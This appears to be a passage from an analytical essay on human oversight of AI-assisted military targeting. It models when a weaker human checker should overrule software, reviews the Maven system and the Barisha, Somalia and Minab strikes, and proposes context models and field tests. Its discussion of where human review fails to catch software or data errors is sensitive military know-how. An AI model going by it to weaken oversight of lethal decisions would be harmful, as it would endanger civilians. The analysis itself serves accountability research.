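A weak operator can still have influence if they and the designers disagree about how bad different errors are. When the machine's d′ was three times the operator's, the score was below 10 per cent if both used similar criteria, but between 40 and 50 per cent if their criteria differed more than tenfold. An operator who considers civilian deaths much worse than the software's designers assumed should overrule it fairly often, even though it is better at telling targets from other objects.

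The formula doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. An operator who overruled the software at random in 6 per cent of cases could score as high as one who overruled it for good reasons. The model avoids this problem by assuming that operators are rational and know how good the machine is. Real people often keep more influence than they should. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where AI was stronger, as one would expect if people kept overruling software that was better than they were.

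### Could a weak checker catch the worst mistakes?

The measure is also an average over all cases, so it doesn't show how much a single decision can matter. The operator in the last row of the table changes only one decision in 10,000 and has a score of 0.2 per cent, but may still be worth having if that decision stops a strike on a school bus. A person who is poor at telling a T-72 from a T-90 may still recognise a bus at once, so a low d′ on ordinary cases doesn't prove that they would miss a gross error.

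Whether this justifies the checker depends on what else the checker does. Let q be the share of the machine's decisions that are gross errors, c the share of these that the person catches, and f the share of all other decisions that the person wrongly overrules. If a gross error does k times as much harm as a wrong overruling, the checker reduces harm when

q × c × k > (1 − q) × f

If a system makes one gross error in 10,000 decisions, a person who catches half of those errors but wrongly overrules one in a hundred of the other decisions will make about 200 wrong overrulings for each gross error caught. The person then does more good than harm only if a gross error is at least 200 times as bad as a wrong overruling. That is easy to believe when the error involves a bus full of children, but harder when it is a mislabelled truck in a routine report, especially once the checker's time is included.

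The weak point in the reply is c. People miss rare things more often, and one case in 10,000 is a hundred times rarer than the cancers in the clinic. They also tend to follow wrong cues, as most of the students with an arrow in their headset did. Some gross errors may be so obvious that people notice them anyway, but that has to be measured under working conditions, because asking people in a quiet room whether they can recognise a bus would give too high a figure.

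Ordinary records can't settle it, because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Evans and colleagues suggest a method that could, which is to plant known cases as a regular check on quality. An imagery cell could plant gross errors that its software has made or might plausibly make, and block any action on them. Some analysts would see the software's wrong label and others only the image, to show how much the label affects the catch rate. The cell would also need to plant correct labels to measure f, and to keep the planted errors rare, since frequent ones would make analysts more alert than usual.

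Such a test is slow to give a precise result. If analysts caught 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent. Halving that range would take about three years at the pace of the clinic study, which planted 50 cancers in nine months.

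## Whether people supply the context in practice, and whether machines can

Planted errors can show whether an analyst notices a school bus that the software has labelled as a military truck. The usual division of work also relies on the person to catch errors that don't show in the picture, such as when a correctly labelled truck is carrying vegetables. This assumes the person has context that the software lacks, and time to use it. The US military's Maven system provides some field evidence, although most of it comes from journalists and the military keeps much of the rest secret.

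### What analysts do with a Maven detection

The name Maven can mean the recognition software that finds objects in drone and satellite images, or Maven Smart System, a map-based program from the data company Palantir that shows those detections beside other intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use the program. A yellow box appears around a possible target in live video, and an analyst checks the label. In the military's public demonstrations, a user then selects the target, compares the weapons that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program.

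The program can also give the analyst context. In 2024, US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software cut the gathering to half their time, they would have nearly 17 times as long for analysis.

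Commanders can also use the time saved to handle more targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. On the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. A single team reviewing them in turn would have had 86 seconds for each. This isn't the actual review time, because many people worked in parallel and could have checked some targets beforehand. But with fewer people per target, it is less likely that one of them knows the place. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not how often the decisions were right.

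### Accuracy in good and bad conditions

The available accuracy figures are old. Bloomberg published Pentagon data comparing Maven with human analysts in 2024. Air Force Times repeated the data in March 2026, along with a general's account of an experimental Air Force system. Figures for the first Maven models come from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as reported in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

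| Who or what identified the objects | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Human analysts | 84% |
| Maven overall, as published in 2024 | about 60% |
| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility, as published in 2024 | below 30% |
| First Maven models, in new terrain | below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Experimental Air Force system, 2021 | about 25% |

The rows come from different tests, and a single percentage doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Current software may also do much better. But the 2024 figures suggest that analysts were then better than Maven at naming objects, so someone checking its labels was adding recognition skill as well as context. Fog hides tanks from people too, and Air Force Times gives no score for analysts in bad weather, so it is unclear how much they added in those conditions.

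The Air Force system reported 90 per cent confidence, but only about a quarter of its answers were right. The general blamed the training data. A rule that referred only low-confidence answers to people would have left most of the errors unreviewed. But a person who knew that the software had not been trained on this kind of terrain could have distrusted all its answers that day. That knowledge is context about the software rather than the target, and using it takes almost no time per image.

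### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi takes this to be the vehicle carrying a man named Barakat and two friends. The attack killed the friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home, and Shabibi writes that they had been working at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

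The software did its usual share of the work well. It searched where people weren't looking and found a real vehicle. People then had to judge, at night and in the middle of a raid, whether the vehicle was a threat, which depended on who was in it and why it was on that road. If Barakat's account is right, they judged wrongly. Shabibi doesn't report what the commander knew or how long the decision took. The yellow box may have made the vehicle look hostile, or the commander might have attacked any vehicle that close to the raid.

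Maven also created the need for a decision, because nobody would have judged a vehicle they hadn't noticed. Better search gives people more objects to judge, many of them harmless, so it can increase the need for context.

### Strikes in Somalia

One case can't show whether such errors became more common. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, looked for a change in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, explains that the number of AI-aided strikes remains classified. Airwars therefore compared all the strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the results, from which the deaths per strike follow:

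| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before, out of an actual rise of 54. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. If about 9 strikes harmed civilians before and 31 to 33 did after, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one of every four or five comparisons.

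Adjusting for the number of strikes could also hide an effect of Maven, because one of its purposes was to find more targets. But US policy changed too. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants, as The Intercept (2020) explained. The administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

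The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules. Monthly figures for harm per strike would help separate the two possible causes. A jump in the spring of 2017 would suggest the rules were responsible, while one that began only in 2018 would make Maven a more plausible cause. The current analysis supports Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but it doesn't show that Maven increased it, and it can't show whether the people who approved the strikes lacked context.

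### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Images also showed new public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

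The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong. It was the only country in the conflict using Tomahawks, and officials told the Times that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion. But Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days later.

Explanations for the strike rest mainly on unnamed officials, and the best supported is outdated intelligence. People briefed on the inquiry told the Times that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still labelled the building as a military target. Bloomberg added in September that an analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019, but had recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123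 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation.

Commanders may also have ignored warnings. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, says that databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, and two sources said the reason was "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

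The role of AI is the most disputed part. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, staff using Maven built and vetted target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Despite his headline, Erfan lists over-reliance on AI as only one of three failures, alongside the old intelligence and deep cuts to civilian-protection staff. Officials had told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

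These accounts can all be true. Maven may have displayed the record exactly as it stood in the database, while some users believed it had also checked the record.

Recognition software may have had no part in the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said the base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance. It had probably come from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. If so, Minab is evidence about how people check a target's record, but not much evidence about how well software recognises buildings.

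The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this. According to lawmakers, a general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, and Central Command has held it since. By early July, commanders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

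### A second look at the same record

If the reports are right, several people could have approved the Minab target without any of them adding context. Comparing the coordinates with the database entry can catch a copying error, but it can't reveal that the entry is ten years old. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, officers are supposed to update it with newer imagery, which would have been an independent check. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery and data a targeter first receives are only a starting point.

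Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains five whose records are out of date. Reviewers who read only the records will find none of them, however many reviewers there are. A reviewer who opens a recent picture of each site and recognises four in five of the changes will find four. Checking every site this way takes 167 hours at ten minutes a target, or seven people working around the clock for a day. At three hours a target, it takes 125 people working for the same day. Most of this work could be finished before a war begins, because buildings don't move.

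People made this kind of error long before Maven. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. The Times reports that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. Users of software may make a similar assumption more readily, since they may believe a program connected to every database has compared them all.

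According to Bloomberg, an analyst supplied context about Minab in 2019 by looking at the site, but the information never reached the people who needed it. Minab therefore doesn't show that people are unable to supply context. The warnings that commanders bypassed also gave some context, though they showed only that the record was old, not what had changed. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a scholar and former naval intelligence officer argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them, and the reports about Minab fit that view.

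They also fit witnesses' warning to Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. Bloomberg's account of hours cut to minutes gives some idea of the scale, but it covers the time taken to prepare whole target lists, not the time each target received.

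### How software can use context

Much of the context that people failed to use in Minab, such as dates, maps and earlier images, was machine-readable. Software can use it to correct its identification of objects in an image. The simplest method is to multiply the odds from the image by the odds for that place, much as a cue changed the odds in the 10,000-patch survey.

Suppose software trained on equal numbers of tanks and tractors gives an object an 80 per cent chance of being a tank, or odds of 4 to 1. At an army depot where tanks outnumber tractors 9 to 1, the odds become 36 to 1, a 97 per cent chance. On farmland with 999 tractors for every tank, the odds become 4 to 999, a 0.4 per cent chance.

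George, Banerjee and Moore (2018), in *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, extended this idea to objects that tend to appear together. They started with the example of a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80 per cent confidence. An operator might raise that to 90 per cent over Kyiv and cut it to 0.01 per cent over New York. They wanted software to make such corrections consistently.

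Their model first learns how common each class of object is in each setting and which classes appear together there. It then treats a scene as the result of several steps. The setting makes some mixtures of objects more likely than others, the mixture determines the likely class of each object, and the class determines what the sensor will probably report. The model works backwards from the actual reports to the most likely classes. If the sensor identifies an object with very high confidence, the model leaves that identification almost unchanged.

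In an invented example, a sensor sees two warheads. One is clearly an Acme, and the other is too blurred to tell whether it is an Acme, a Globex or a Triozap. The answer depends on which of three imaginary countries launched them:

| What the model takes into account | Chance that the blurred warhead is a Triozap |
|---|---|
| The sensor alone | 33% |
| Utah launched them, and often uses Triozaps | 42% |
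| Utah also rarely launches Triozaps with Acmes | 31% |
| Ohio launched them, and often uses the two together | 67% |
| Iowa launched them, and rarely uses Triozaps | 16% |

George and colleagues also trained the model on about 82,000 labelled everyday photographs. They gave it a picture of a dog beside a blurred object that could equally be another dog, a cat or a pair of skis. Using patterns from all the photographs, the model lowered its estimate of the chance that the object was skis from 33 to 22 per cent. The estimate was less than 1 per cent when the researchers specified that the picture was an animal photograph, and 64 per cent when they specified that it was a sports photograph.

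The researchers chose the sensor's readings themselves, so these examples show how the calculation works but don't test its accuracy. They also show how much the result depends on the description of the setting. In the photographs, changing the description moved skis from the least likely answer to the most likely.

A stale record could mislead software in the same way. Suppose a database still lists the site of a school as a naval base, and 99 in 100 buildings with such an entry are military. A program detects a painted playground in an image and gives the building an 80 per cent chance of being a school and a 20 per cent chance of being military. Combined with the database entry, the odds are 99 to 4, or a 96 per cent chance, that the building is military, so the stale record outweighs a correct reading of the image.

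The program could allow for the age of the entry. If it assumed a 30 per cent chance that the entry was out of date, and treated an outdated entry as no evidence either way, the result would fall to 57 per cent. That should be far too low to approve a strike, and would be a reason to send the case to a person with a recent picture and enough time to study it.

### Context from newer software

Newer software can draw on much more than location and nearby objects. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that large language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, according to CSIS. He also said that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Interpreting intent comes close to working out what a target has been doing, which Wylie and colleagues rated in 1975 as work for a person. But Batir gave no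 error rates, so his account doesn't show how often the models' interpretations are right.

After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg. The Decoder reports a simpler proposal, in which software would compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. The school in Minab had its own website, so a check of public sources might well have flagged it.

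Such a check could save a great deal of time even if it were often wrong. If it flagged 90 per cent of the five stale records in the list of 1,000 targets and 5 per cent of the sound ones, it would flag about 54 targets, including four or five of the stale ones. At ten minutes each, a person could examine all 54 in nine hours, while the whole list would take 167 hours. An enemy could exploit the check by putting false entries on public maps, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than remove the target automatically.

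Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, could go further than a table of odds. Such a model could compare the picture of a playground with an old database entry, detect the conflict and describe it to an analyst. Testing is needed to find out how often it would do this correctly, since it might also report a conflict that doesn't exist or explain away a real one.

A person may know things that no database contains, such as what a local contact said that morning. In Minab, though, software could in principle have retrieved the missing facts. A person doesn't have to supply context of that kind, but someone still has to decide what to do when the sources conflict.

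### Evidence that would settle the matter

Field records would have to show which decisions involved AI, and even the military may not currently know. Airwars asked Central Command about a 2024 strike that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman. A spokesperson said there was no indication of AI in the targeting, then said the command had no way of knowing whether the strike was one of 85 that an official had described as AI-aided. None of the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments that Airwars has reviewed so far examined the technology used to select the target.

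A useful log would record the software's label and score, the sources the reviewer opened, the time spent and the decision. It would have to cover rejected targets as well as strikes, because otherwise nobody can tell how often people supply the missing context. Barisha and Minab are public because people died there, but an analyst's decision to reject a box the software drew around a school bus goes unreported. Someone also has to establish afterwards what was there. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

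Field logs can't show what software would have done with the same information, but researchers could test this by giving analysts and current vision-language models recent sites whose real use is known, including some with outdated database entries. Both groups would judge some sites from the image alone, and others from the image, the records and their dates, and a public map. The difference between a group's two scores would show how much the context helped it. In a third condition, analysts would review the model's answers using all the same material. If their review didn't improve on the model's answers, the analysts would be adding no useful context of their own, at least none that the test allowed them to use.

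The test would have to run at several speeds, from a few seconds for each site to ten minutes, because a map doesn't help an analyst who has no time to open it. If each condition used a separate set of sites, the test would need about 290 outdated entries per condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 70 and 80 per cent. The sites should have changed use after the models' training data ends, so that the answers aren't in that data.
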